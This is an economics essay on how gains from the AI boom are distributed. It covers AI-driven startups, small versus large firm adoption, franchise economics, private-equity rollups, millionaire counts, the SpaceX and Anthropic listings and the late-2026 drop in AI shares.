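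His results fit the argument about competition. New firms are arriving fastest in the fields where AI helps most, so a consultant who uses AI to cut her costs also faces many more new competitors. Most of these new firms are tiny. Applications that mention planned wages fell over the same period, by about 28% in a sector of average AI exposure.

Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, are more hopeful about jobs. They compared industries before and after the first popular AI image and text generators, measuring exposure by how often people used the Claude chatbot for each industry's tasks. Highly exposed industries produced 20% more startups than less exposed ones. The typical new firm in an exposed industry was smaller, but employment in very young firms there rose by 7% and their average pay by 5%. More of the startups were in places with little venture capital, which suggests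 founders outside the usual technology centres benefited too. The founders had mostly worked for growing companies and had not suffered pay cuts, so they seem to have started firms by choice.

Other studies also link AI to smaller new firms. In China, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that places with more AI skills saw a jump in small new firms after ChatGPT's release, equal to 6% of all new firms in the country, while the number of large new firms fell. Bowen's *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (2026), which used data from the payroll company Gusto, found that American firms founded in 2024 in industries that use AI had about 6% fewer employees after a year than firms founded in 2023. An American study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (2026) found that startups whose tasks overlapped with AI cut staff, mainly junior employees, but then grew faster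 and raised money sooner.

A one-person firm can give its owner a good income, but she can seldom sell it for much because the profit usually ends when she leaves. Teams also still seem to get the best results. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. Launches by solo founders rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, but teams continued to dominate the top of the rankings.

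### Do large firms gain more than small ones?

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks American firms with employees whether they used AI in the past two weeks. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026.

| Number of employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
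| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Large firms use AI the most, but the smallest firms use it slightly more than those with five to 19 employees. This comparison also favors large firms, because a firm counts as using AI even if only one worker does. If one worker in 100 used AI at work, about 95% of firms with 300 workers would have at least one user, but only 3% of firms with three workers would. A "yes" from a firm with three people is therefore much better evidence of how the firm works than a "yes" from a firm with 300.

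The share of employers using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 25.0% a year later, according to Census figures reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. After an executive order, the Census Bureau reworded the question in October 2026 to ask about "Super Intelligence", but the figures barely changed. Small firms fell behind for a time. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 at firms with 20 or more employees but didn't change significantly at smaller ones.

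Private data give much higher figures. Two-thirds of small-business owners said they used AI in a Gusto survey covered by O'Bannon (2026) in *Small Business Owners Are More Confident in Their Own Companies*. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses spending records from Ramp, a corporate card company, and reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. Ramp's customers are probably more comfortable with new software than the average corner shop. Small firms lag behind larger ones in those records too, but industry matters much more than size.

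Jeffrey Allen (2026), an economist at the Fed, explains in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that much of the disagreement between estimates of AI adoption comes from whom researchers count. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of workers. Counting each firm once gave an adoption rate of 18% in late 2025, and a survey of executives that weighted firms by their employees gave 78%. He concludes that adoption rates can't show whether AI is helping large firms pull ahead or helping small ones compete.

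Few firms say AI has changed their employment so far. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in a Census supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had reduced it and 95.7% reported no change. Large and small firms gave similar answers. These results give little support to the argument in *Empowering Small Business* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that AI use is adding jobs at small firms. Most of the nearly 6,000 executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) also reported no effect on jobs, though on average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

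There are some signs that stronger firms gain more from AI. Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at more productive firms, and also at younger ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that firms using AI in more parts of the business perform better commercially, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on it. Among firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions. Marciniak cites a 2024 study by Babina and colleagues, which found that American firms investing more in AI grew faster in sales and employment, and that larger firms received most of this benefit. That study used data from before ChatGPT, when using AI usually meant hiring specialists. Small firms can now rent AI tools that only large firms could once build, so the advantage of size may have shrunk.

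### Trials with entrepreneurs

Randomised trials give better evidence, because the researchers decide who gets AI help. Nicholas Otis and four co-authors ran the best-known one with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose firms included farms, restaurants, clothes shops and internet cafés, according to Columbia Business School. Half of the owners could consult an adviser over WhatsApp that was built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used a chatbot, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

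*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that, on average, an AI adviser had no detectable effect on business owners' revenue or profit. Owners who were doing badly at the start did almost 10% worse with the adviser, while those who were doing well may have done over 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Chatbots often suggest cutting prices and advertising more to win customers, and an owner with thin margins can lose money by doing both.

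Researchers have found the opposite for single tasks. In an experiment Barr describes, professionals who used AI for short writing assignments worked 40% faster, the quality of their work was 18% higher, and the weakest writers improved most. The AI wrote the text for the professionals, whereas the Kenyan owners had to judge which suggestions suited their business.

If the Kenyan result holds elsewhere, AI could make more owners rich without raising the average owner's profit. The AI adviser seems to have helped owners who were already doing well, and such people head most households near the $5 million line. But the trial took place in 2023 with a model far weaker than today's, and 640 firms are too few to rule out a modest average gain. Current AI agents can also do some of the work themselves, which might help owners who choose badly among suggestions, or let them carry out bad ideas faster.

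Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, ran a newer trial with 515 fast-growing startups and gave some of them examples of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for it than the others, mostly in product development and strategy. Many firms that already have the tools evidently don't know where to use them. However, startup founders aren't typical small-business owners, and a hair salon has fewer possible uses for AI.

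### How franchising works

Someone who doubts their own judgement can buy a business that somebody else has designed. A franchisor owns a brand and a way of running an outlet. A franchisee pays to use them, funds the outlet, hires the staff and keeps the remaining profit. Fast food is the best-known example, but gyms, hotels, cleaning firms and home-care agencies also use franchising.

The franchisee pays an upfront fee, often $20,000 to $50,000, and then a royalty throughout the contract, which usually lasts 10 to 20 years. The royalty is commonly 4% to 8% of sales, and an advertising fund takes a few per cent more. McDonald's raised its royalty for new American restaurants from 4% to 5% in 2024. Building and equipping an outlet costs far more than the fee, from tens of thousands of dollars for a cleaning business to well over $1 million for a restaurant.

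Many contracts also include a territory, an area where the franchisor promises not to open another outlet of the same brand. A territory does not keep out rival brands, and some franchisors offer none. Territories matter because the royalty depends on sales, not profit, so a franchisor may collect more from two outlets on the same street than from one, even if neither owner makes money. The number of Subway shops in the United States fell from about 27,000 in 2015 to fewer than 20,000 in 2024, after years of complaints from owners that the company had put shops too close together.

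If AI cuts an outlet's wage bill by $90,000, a royalty on sales gives the franchisor no direct claim on the saving. The franchisor can still collect part of it by charging a technology fee, requiring owners to buy its software, or asking for more when the contract comes up for renewal. In 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates the sale of franchises in the United States, warned that franchisors may not add fees they didn't disclose before the sale, such as technology fees. But many contracts disclose from the start that such fees can rise.

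### Who owns the outlets and what they earn

Most American franchisees still own a single outlet, but they no longer own most of the outlets. FRANdata, a research firm that tracks the industry, counted about 43,000 franchisees with more than one outlet around 2020. They held some 223,000 outlets, or 54% of the total it tracked. Single-outlet owners held the rest and made up about four-fifths of all franchisees. The largest operators are big companies. Flynn Group, partly owned by a Canadian teachers' pension fund, runs close to 3,000 restaurants and gyms under brands such as Applebee's, Taco Bell and Planet Fitness.

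Private equity firms have mostly bought the franchisors. Roark Capital bought Subway in 2024, and Blackstone agreed that year to buy a majority of Jersey Mike's, another sandwich chain, in a deal that valued the chain at about $8 billion. A brand that collects 6% of sales from thousands of outlets without paying their rent or wages is attractive to a fund.

Most franchisees earn an ordinary living. The research firm Franchise Business Review surveyed about 28,500 owners in the 2010s and found an average income of around $80,000 a year before tax. Half of them earned less than $50,000, and 7% earned more than $250,000. The survey covers owners who were still in business, so it leaves out the worst results.

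Independent research doesn't support the very high success rates that franchise salespeople have long advertised. The economist Timothy Bates followed American firms founded in the mid-1980s and found that about 35% of franchises had closed by 1991, compared with 28% of independent businesses. But Parsa and colleagues found that 57% of franchised restaurants in Columbus, Ohio, closed or changed hands within three years in the late 1990s, compared with 61% of independents. Lafontaine, Zapletal and Zhang later used national Census records and found that franchises survive slightly more often, mainly in their first years. Buying a known brand slightly reduces the risk of a new business, but the owner pays for it every month.

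### An invented outlet

Suppose a franchisee owns one restaurant with sales of $1.5 million a year. He spends $450,000 on labour and pays 9% of sales, or $135,000, in royalties and advertising fees. Food, rent and everything else cost $795,000, leaving $120,000, which is both his profit and his pay for managing the restaurant. AI then takes orders, plans shifts and handles stock, cutting the labour bill by 20%, or $90,000.

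If nothing else changed, his profit would rise to $210,000. But suppose the nearby chains make the same saving and prices fall by 5%, while he serves the same number of meals. His sales then fall by $75,000. His royalty and advertising fees fall by $6,750 because sales are lower, but the franchisor adds a technology fee of 1% of sales, which costs him $14,250. After these changes, he keeps $7,500 of the saving.

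| | Sales | Labour | Payments to the franchisor | Other costs | Owner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,500,000 | $450,000 | $135,000 | $795,000 | $120,000 |
| AI, nothing else changes | $1,500,000 | $360,000 | $135,000 | $795,000 | $210,000 |
| AI, technology fee, prices hold | $1,500,000 | $360,000 | $150,000 | $795,000 | $195,000 |
| AI, technology fee, prices fall 5% | $1,425,000 | $360,000 | $142,500 | $795,000 | $127,500 |

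In the last row, customers get $75,000 of the $90,000, and the owner and the franchisor get $7,500 each. The owner's workers lose $90,000 in pay. A slightly larger price cut, of about 5.6%, would leave the owner no better off than before he had AI.

The result is harsher because it assumes that lower prices bring in no extra customers. If 5% more people came and ingredients cost 30% of the original sales, the extra meals would add about $42,000 to his profit, provided the same staff could serve them. For every restaurant in town to gain customers like this, people would have to eat out more, not just switch between chains.

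Local market power changes the result far more. If his restaurant is the only one at a motorway exit, he has no reason to cut prices, so he keeps $75,000 after the technology fee and his profit rises to $195,000. But the franchisor may notice which outlets have no competition and ask their owners for more money at renewal.

Suppose AI does enough of the office work that he can run five outlets instead of one. He buys four more at $400,000 each, borrows the $1.6 million at 8% over ten years, and pays a manager $60,000 a year at each new outlet.

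| | Profit from one outlet | Profit from five outlets | Profit from five after loan payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices hold | $195,000 | $735,000 | $497,000 |
| Prices fall 5% | $127,500 | $397,500 | $159,000 |

With market power, he could become wealthy. If he saves $200,000 a year after tax and living costs and earns 5% on it, he has $2.5 million after ten years. His five outlets, free of debt, would be worth about $3.4 million if valued at five times the profit left after paying a manager to replace him, bringing the total to nearly $6 million.

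If prices fall by 5%, then until he has repaid the loan, he earns only about $31,500 a year more with the four extra outlets than he would with one outlet. If prices fall by 7%, he has $24,000 a year left to live on. Running more outlets multiplies whatever margin competition leaves, but the debt makes even a small drop in that margin dangerous.

The number of outlets also limits how many owners can take this route. If the typical owner went from one outlet to five and the number of outlets stayed the same, four out of five owners would have to sell. AI could therefore produce more rich franchisees but fewer franchisees overall, speeding up a consolidation that began before chatbots existed.

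### Investors who buy small firms to run them with AI

Some investors think they can capture the gains better than existing owners. They buy many small service firms in the same trade, give them the same AI tools and run them as a single company. General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, set aside about $1.5 billion for this in 2024 and has backed groups in call centres, IT support and property management. Its investors say that in early tests AI could handle 38% of the routine tasks of an IT support firm. Thrive Holdings, set up by another venture firm, has backed a group that buys accountancy practices. OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings in December 2025, which gives the AI developer a share in firms that earn money from work its models do.

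A hypothetical accountancy firm shows why investors might buy small firms and use AI to cut their costs. The firm has revenue of $4 million, a payroll of $2.6 million, other costs of $800,000 and a profit of $600,000. The owner sells it for six times profit, or $3.6 million. The buyer uses AI to cut payroll by 30%, or $780,000, which raises profit to $1.38 million and the firm's value, at the same multiple, to $8.3 million. Large groups usually sell for a higher multiple than small firms because they depend less on any one person or client. At ten times profit, the firm would add $13.8 million to the value of the group.

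Clients might demand a share of the gains. If competition cut the firm's fees by 10%, its profit would fall to $980,000 and its value, at six times profit, to $5.9 million. That is still far more than the buyer paid, but it leaves much less room for error, and the buyer still has to build the software, keep the clients when the old owner leaves and persuade the remaining staff to change how they work. These groups are young, and results from a pilot project are weak evidence of what a hundred merged firms will earn.

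Whether existing owners benefit depends on how many buyers want their firms. A lone buyer can pay $3.6 million and keep the gain from AI. If several funds believe the firm will be worth $5.9 million to them, they will bid the price up towards that figure, and the retiring owner will get much of the gain without having used AI. The sale might take her past the $5 million line. This could happen to many people in a short time, because about half of the owners of American firms with employees are 55 or older. But if buyers think AI will wipe out the trade's fees, they will offer less than before or nothing, and owners who planned to retire on the sale will lose out.

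For the young accountant who hoped to buy into the firm, a quarter of the practice would have cost $900,000 at the old valuation. It would cost nearly $1.5 million at the new one, if the fund let her buy it at all. The fund's investors, mostly pension funds, endowments and rich families, get the profits instead.

She can still start her own practice, and AI makes that cheaper than ever. With a few clients and no junior staff, she can offer much of what the large group offers, and many people seem to be trying this, judging by the figures on new professional firms. Buyouts are a bigger obstacle to new owners in trades where the law limits the number of sellers, such as car dealing.

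## Who has gained from the AI boom so far?

Most of the gains have gone to people who already owned a lot of shares. By raising share prices, the boom has probably pushed well over 100,000 American households past $10 million in wealth. Stock given to staff at the two largest newly listed companies has made perhaps 10,000 millionaires. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon create more millionaires than the internet had, but banks' counts of millionaires are rising much more slowly than that would require.

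### Huang's prediction

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the All-In podcast that AI would create more millionaires in five years than the internet had in twenty, according to *AI Will Create More Millionaires in the Next 5 Years* (Shibu, 2025). He reasoned that AI lets anyone write software by describing it in ordinary language, so more people can build and sell products. He also said he had created more billionaires on his management team than any other chief executive, but those managers got rich from Nvidia shares.

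The prediction is hard to check because nobody records why a household became a millionaire. A fair test would count every new millionaire in each technology's period, whatever the cause. By Wolff's count, the number of American households with wealth above a fixed line, a little over $2 million in today's money, rose from 3.0 million in 1995 to 9.1 million in 2016. To beat that increase of 6.1 million, the number would have to grow by more than 1.2 million a year until the middle of 2030.

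| Count | Period | Rise a year | Rise in five years at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households above Wolff's line | 1995–2016 | 290,000 | 1.5 million |
| Households above Wolff's line | 2019–2025 | about 1.1 million | about 5.6 million |
| UBS, adults with $1 million | 2025 | 441,000 | 2.2 million |
| Capgemini, people with $1 million to invest | 2024 | 562,000 | 2.8 million |
| Pace Huang needs | 2025–2030 | over 1.2 million | over 6.1 million |

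The second row comes closest, but half of that period was before ChatGPT's release. It also compares Wolff's 2019 count with the Fed's 2025 survey, which counts cars as wealth, so the true rise is a little smaller.

The number of American millionaires grew by 441,000 in 2025, according to UBS, an increase of only about 2%. Lichtenberg reports that this was nearly half of the world's new millionaires, and that for the first time on record the number of millionaires grew in all 56 markets the bank tracks. In 2024 UBS had forecast 3.47 million more American millionaires by 2028, or about 695,000 a year, according to Grieve, in *Why the Number of Millionaires Is Exploding Worldwide*. The actual increase was more than a third below that pace, even though 2025 was a strong year for shares.

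UBS and Capgemini don't adjust their $1 million threshold for inflation, so their counts should rise faster than the inflation-adjusted count for 2019–2025, but they rise more slowly. The sources' counts differ by more than AI could plausibly have added so far, so anyone who wants to settle the bet in 2030 should choose which count to use now.

None of these counts separates out the entrepreneurs Huang described. Applications for new businesses have risen fastest in fields where AI helps most, but most of those businesses are too new and too small to have made their owners rich.

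### Which groups gained?

The top 0.1% of American households gained about $14.5 trillion between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2026. Osmonbekov (2026), in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, calculates from the Fed's quarterly accounts that their wealth more than doubled, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew 68%. Pringle (2026), in *Get used to the K-shaped economy*, gives figures for 2010 that allow a comparison with the previous decade.

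| Group | Gain, end of 2019 to mid-2026 | Gain per household | Growth a year, 2010–2019 | Growth a year, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | $14.5 trillion | about $106 million | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| Rest of the top 1% | $13.2 trillion | about $11 million | 6.5% | 8.3% |

Consumer prices rose by about 30% after 2019, much faster than in the decade before. After inflation, annual wealth growth for the top 0.1% rose from about 6% to 7.5%, while for the rest of the top 1% it slowed slightly, from about 4.6% to 4%.

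They did so because they own more shares. The group's shares and funds were worth $16.2 trillion in mid-2026. If these made up a little under half of its wealth in 2019, they account for roughly $10 trillion of the gain. In the second quarter of 2026 they rose by about $2.9 trillion, as much as the group's net worth did. The other households in the top 1% hold more of their wealth in property and retirement accounts.

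The average household in the top 0.1% now has 7.7 times as much wealth as the average household in the rest of the top 1%, the highest ratio since the Fed's series began in 1989. The ratio reached 6.5 in early 1998, fell to about 5 by early 2003 after the internet crash, and climbed back to 6.3 before the financial crisis. It seems to rise and fall with the stock market. Zwick told Osmonbekov that the present gap feels more like a product of particular shocks than of a deep change in the economy.

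He also pointed out two limits of the data. The Fed assumes that every group holds the same mix of shares, so its accounts can't show whether the richest hold a larger proportion of AI stocks than other people do. The accounts also count whoever is in the richest group each quarter, so some of its gain comes from newcomers whose companies shot up replacing families whose companies did badly.

### Why the bottom half's wealth grew fastest

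The poorest half of households had by far the fastest percentage growth in wealth. Their wealth rose 1,189%, from $330 billion in the third quarter of 2010 to $4.25 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, while that of the top 0.1% rose 281%.

The percentage is so large because the starting point was close to zero. In 2010 house prices had collapsed and many families owed nearly as much as they owned. A family with a $150,000 house and a $145,000 mortgage, for example, would have a net worth of $5,000. If the house's value rises by a third, to $200,000, and the family pays the mortgage down to $135,000, its net worth is $65,000, or 13 times as much. Something similar happened to the bottom half as a whole, whose average net worth per household rose from about $5,600 to about $62,000.

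The top 0.1% gained $4.70 over those 15 years for every dollar the bottom half gained. *Wealth Inequality Has Grown During the Trump Administration* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, finds that the top 0.1% have gained more than 8,000 times as much per household as the bottom half since the end of 2024. The bottom half has 500 times as many households, so the top 0.1% gained at least $16 in total for each dollar the bottom half gained. The bottom half has therefore fallen further behind during the AI boom than during the recovery in house prices.

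The Fed's household survey shows a similar pattern. The typical family's net worth barely rose between 2022 and 2025, while the typical high-income family's rose by almost a third.

### How much of this came from AI?

ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 roughly marks the start of the AI boom. American home prices rose by about 40% in the three years before the release and by about 10% in the three years after. By contrast, the Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted heavily toward technology companies, rose by 28% between the end of 2019 and ChatGPT's release, and then by about 140% up to its record in October 2026.

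The earlier gains had little to do with AI. The Fed cut interest rates almost to zero in 2020, so buyers could borrow at under 3% and bid up house prices. The government also sent most adults up to $3,200 in three payments, which helped poorer families save and pay off debts. Then the Fed raised rates steeply, and the housing market slowed. Zwick told Osmonbekov that house prices have since fallen relative to shares in some parts of the country. People whose wealth is mostly in their house made most of their gains before the AI boom began.

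AI can't explain the whole rise in share prices either, because ChatGPT came out near the bottom of a slump. The Nasdaq's October 2026 record is about 72% above its earlier peak in November 2021. Inflation also raised companies' sales and profits.

Innes McFee, the chief executive of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, said in January 2026 that AI had raised American household wealth by more than 7%. Pringle, who reported the speech, doesn't explain how the firm made the estimate or what starting date it used, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. If household wealth was $172 trillion in late 2025 and AI had raised it by 7%, AI had added about $11 trillion. The seven largest technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, grew in value from about $7 trillion at the end of 2022 to about $21 trillion in January 2026, a gain of $14 trillion.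 Foreigners own about a fifth of American shares, so Americans would have received about $11 trillion of that gain.

The 7% estimate therefore seems to hold only if AI caused nearly all of the rise in those seven companies' value. Starting from the end of 2021, before the slump, would cut the estimate to between 4% and 5%. Counting chip suppliers, power companies and private AI firms would raise it again. A range of 4% to 8% seems reasonable, but the whole range depends on share prices, which could fall.

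If the $11 trillion gain was split in proportion to share ownership, the top tenth of households received about $680,000 each on average, and the other nine-tenths about $17,000. Many of the other nine-tenths own no shares and received nothing. By the Pareto formula, a 7% rise in wealth near the $10 million line would have lifted about 180,000 households over it, out of the two million above it.

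McFee expects the gap between rich and poor to keep widening until about 2035. He thinks AI could narrow it eventually, but only once it makes people in low-skilled jobs more productive and so raises their real wages.

### How the gains reach ordinary savers

An index fund buys shares in every company in a stock index, in proportion to their value, so anyone who owned one had a small stake in Nvidia before its shares soared. Shibu reports that Nvidia's shares rose by 1,554% in the five years to July 2025. Someone with $10,000 in a fund tracking the 500 largest American companies in July 2020 had about $90 in Nvidia, and those shares were worth about $1,500 five years later. That one company added 14% to the value of the original investment. This is a very good return, but it made few millionaires because few families had much money in the fund.

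Savers with a 401(k) gain directly when the shares in it rise. A retired teacher with a traditional pension usually doesn't, because the plan promises a fixed monthly sum. When the pension fund's shares rise, the school district has to contribute less, so the gain goes to the district and its taxpayers.

Index funds also held an indirect stake in Anthropic before it listed, because they owned shares in Amazon and Google, which each owned part of the company. At the listing price, those two companies' stakes came to about half a percent of the value of the 500 largest companies, so a family with $100,000 in a fund tracking those 500 had about $500 in Anthropic.

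Amazon and Google have together invested about $51 billion in Anthropic and had a paper gain of roughly $260 billion at the listing price, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. If Americans owned all of both companies and the gain were divided in proportion to share ownership, the top tenth of households would get about $16,000 each and other households about $380 each.

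### SpaceX and its welders

Staff with company stock gain much more, but there are far fewer of them. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, listed on June 12, 2026. It had bought his AI company, xAI, four months earlier, so only part of its value comes from AI. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the investment platform Hill.com that the listing would make more than 4,400 current and former employees millionaires, and that about 400 of them could have over $100 million. SpaceX has about 22,000 workers, according to Quartz (2026), so the estimate implies that at most about a fifth of them became millionaires.

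The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO is expected to mint 4,000 new millionaires* notes that the 4,400 figure is a model's estimate, which the company hasn't confirmed. Most employees must also wait 90 to 180 days after a listing to sell their shares.

Waiting to sell can be expensive. Juan Hernandez, a former SpaceX welder who had earned $28 an hour, owned 6,500 shares. They were worth about $880,000 at the offer price of $135 and $1,046,175 on the first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Former SpaceX welder becomes a millionaire after historic IPO* (2026). By the end of July the price had dropped to $108.37, according to Murdock's *Millionaires and Billionaires Are Blooming Like Red Roses* (2026), an opinion column that celebrates the new fortunes. Hernandez's shares were then worth about $704,000. He had still gained more than most welders earn in ten years, but headlines still called him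 a millionaire.

Some gains reach people who never worked for the company. The Next Web reports that the average home price in Cameron County, Texas, where SpaceX builds and launches rockets, rose from about $131,000 in 2014 to more than $281,000 in April 2026. The increase helped owners and hurt renters and first-time buyers. But national home prices roughly doubled over the same years, so SpaceX probably explains only a small part of the rise.

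### Who owns Anthropic?

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share, and its filings show unusually clearly who profits from an AI developer. The table values each holding at that price and gives it as a percentage of the $1.5 trillion valuation, which counts options and convertible notes as if they were already shares.

| Owner | Value at $83 a share | Share of the total |
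|---|---|---|
| Amazon, including notes it can convert into shares | $289 billion | 19% |
| Staff, through options and restricted stock | $232 billion | 15% |
| Google | $147 billion | 10% |
| The seven co-founders | $140 billion | 9% |
| Buyers in the public offering | $81 billion | 5% |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | $70 billion | 5% |
| Everyone else, mainly earlier private investors | about $540 billion | 36% |

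The figures for the co-founders and the fund come from *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each co-founder owns about 1.4% of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stakes, which would leave each with about $4 billion at the listing price.

Private investors in Anthropic made fortunes that ordinary savers could not, because the public could buy shares only at the IPO. Sound Ventures, a venture capital firm co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, invested $435 million, and its stake is now worth around $7 billion, about 16 times as much (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for small investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), and those shares amount to at most about 1% of the company.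 Small investors paid $83 a share, while investors in the private round that spring had paid the equivalent of $58.90.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, and the staff's $232 billion in equity averages about $44 million each, as Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. That average overstates what a typical employee holds. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) explains that it doesn't subtract the $2.91 that staff pay on average to turn each option into a share, or tax, which can take about half in California. Some of the awards belong to former employees, some haven't yet vested, and people who joined early hold far more than recent recruits.

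Hill.com estimated in November that nearly every Anthropic employee had become a millionaire, that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million and that 600 had more than $100 million. CNBC put the number with more than $100 million at 400 or more. In July, when Anthropic's latest valuation was $965 billion, Hill.com had expected only 50 people to have that much. A 55% rise in the company's value should roughly double the number of people above a high threshold, which can't explain a rise from 50 to 600. Either Hill.com changed its assumptions or the filing showed that early staff held much more than outsiders had thought. These counts are accurate to within a factor of two at best.

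Both listings were generous to staff by the standards of earlier booms. Estimates at the time were that Google's listing in 2004 and Facebook's in 2012 each created about 1,000 millionaires. If Huang meant people who get rich from stock in technology companies, his prediction looks good so far.

About 1.6 million owners of private businesses have at least $10 million, roughly 570 for each Anthropic employee who has that much. It would take 570 listings of Anthropic's size to produce as many employees with that much as there are owners, and those companies would together be worth five times everything American households now own. Employee stock can make a city like San Francisco much richer, but it can't add much to the national count of wealthy households, whereas rising share prices and rising profits at small firms can.

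Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of wealth so concentrated that it "will break society", Fore reports. He thinks people who get rich from AI should be willing to give away their wealth and their power.

### Taiwan and South Korea

AI has already raised growth much more in the places that make its chips than elsewhere. Taiwan's economy grew by more than 8% in 2025, its fastest rate in about 15 years, mainly because of exports of chips and AI servers. Regular pay there rose by about 3%, or between 1% and 2% after inflation. Wages may still catch up, but after one year, Taiwan's boom suggests that ordinary pay can lag well behind growth.

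South Korea's economy grew by only about 1% in 2025, even though its chip exports reached a record of more than $170 billion. Its two big memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, made huge profits while many other industries struggled.

Workers at the chip companies have received large bonuses. TSMC, Taiwan's largest chip maker, paid its staff about NT$140 billion in bonuses and profit sharing for 2024, an average of more than $60,000 each. In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed with its union to share 10% of its operating profit with employees and remove the cap on bonuses. This brought the average payment for 2025 to more than 100 million won, about $70,000.

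A worker who saved $50,000 of such bonuses each year and earned 5% on the money would be a millionaire in about 14 years. But memory prices rarely stay high for that long. SK Hynix made a large loss in 2023 and paid no profit share for that year. It also employs only about 34,000 people, roughly one in 800 South Korean workers.

Many more people own shares. Around 14 million South Koreans do, and more than half of Taiwan's people have a brokerage account. But foreign investors own more than 70% of TSMC and about half of Samsung and SK Hynix, so a large part of the boom's profit goes abroad. Americans with international index funds receive some of it.

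UBS forecast in 2024 that Taiwan would gain 369,000 millionaires by 2028, a 47% increase and the fastest growth of any market. Grieve reports that the bank expected some of the increase to come from growing local wealth, mainly due to the chip industry, and "a substantial chunk" from rich foreigners moving there. The expected increase is more than four times TSMC's workforce, so most of the new millionaires would have to be shareholders, property owners and immigrants. UBS forecast a 27% increase in South Korea, or 348,000 people. Both forecasts predate the strongest part of the chip boom, and neither shows how many people have since become millionaires.

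### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (The Next Web, 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq was about where it had been a month earlier.

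Reuters reported that investors had hoped Anthropic's listing would revive the industry (*Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99 on the first day (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Three trading days later they had fallen below the $83 offer price (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). By December 4 they had recovered to close at $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026). The table shows how the staff's paper wealth changed with each price, before tax and the cost of the options.

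| Moment | Share price | Staff options and stock | Average per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $232 billion | $44 million |
| Peak, November 19 | $114.99 | $322 billion | $61 million |
| First close, November 19 | $97.17 | $272 billion | $51 million |
| Low, November 24 | $75.61 | $212 billion | $40 million |
| Close, December 4 | $91.88 | $257 billion | $49 million |

The staff lost $110 billion on paper between the peak and the low but were still very rich. On December 4, small investors who bought at the opening price were down 18%, while those who got shares at the offer price were up 11%.

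The effect on the whole country was larger. If shares owned by the top 0.1% of households fell as much as the Nasdaq, those households lost about $2 trillion, or $15 million each. That is probably an upper limit, because they also own companies unconnected with AI. It is less than they gained from shares in the second quarter of 2026, and about a seventh of their gains since 2019. The bottom half of households own almost no shares outside retirement accounts and lost very little, so the fall will have narrowed the wealth gap slightly.

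The fall in share prices also cut the number of wealthy households. If shares make up about a third of the wealth of families near $10 million, a 12% fall in share prices reduces their wealth by about 4%. By the Pareto formula, that moves 100,000 or more households below $10 million. The two-month fall may therefore have moved more than ten times as many people below that level as the SpaceX and Anthropic listings moved above it.

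Staff carry more of this risk than other shareholders because most of their wealth is in one company and they can't sell their shares freely. Fore reports that Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. Whether the rest makes them rich depends on the share price in 2027 and later.

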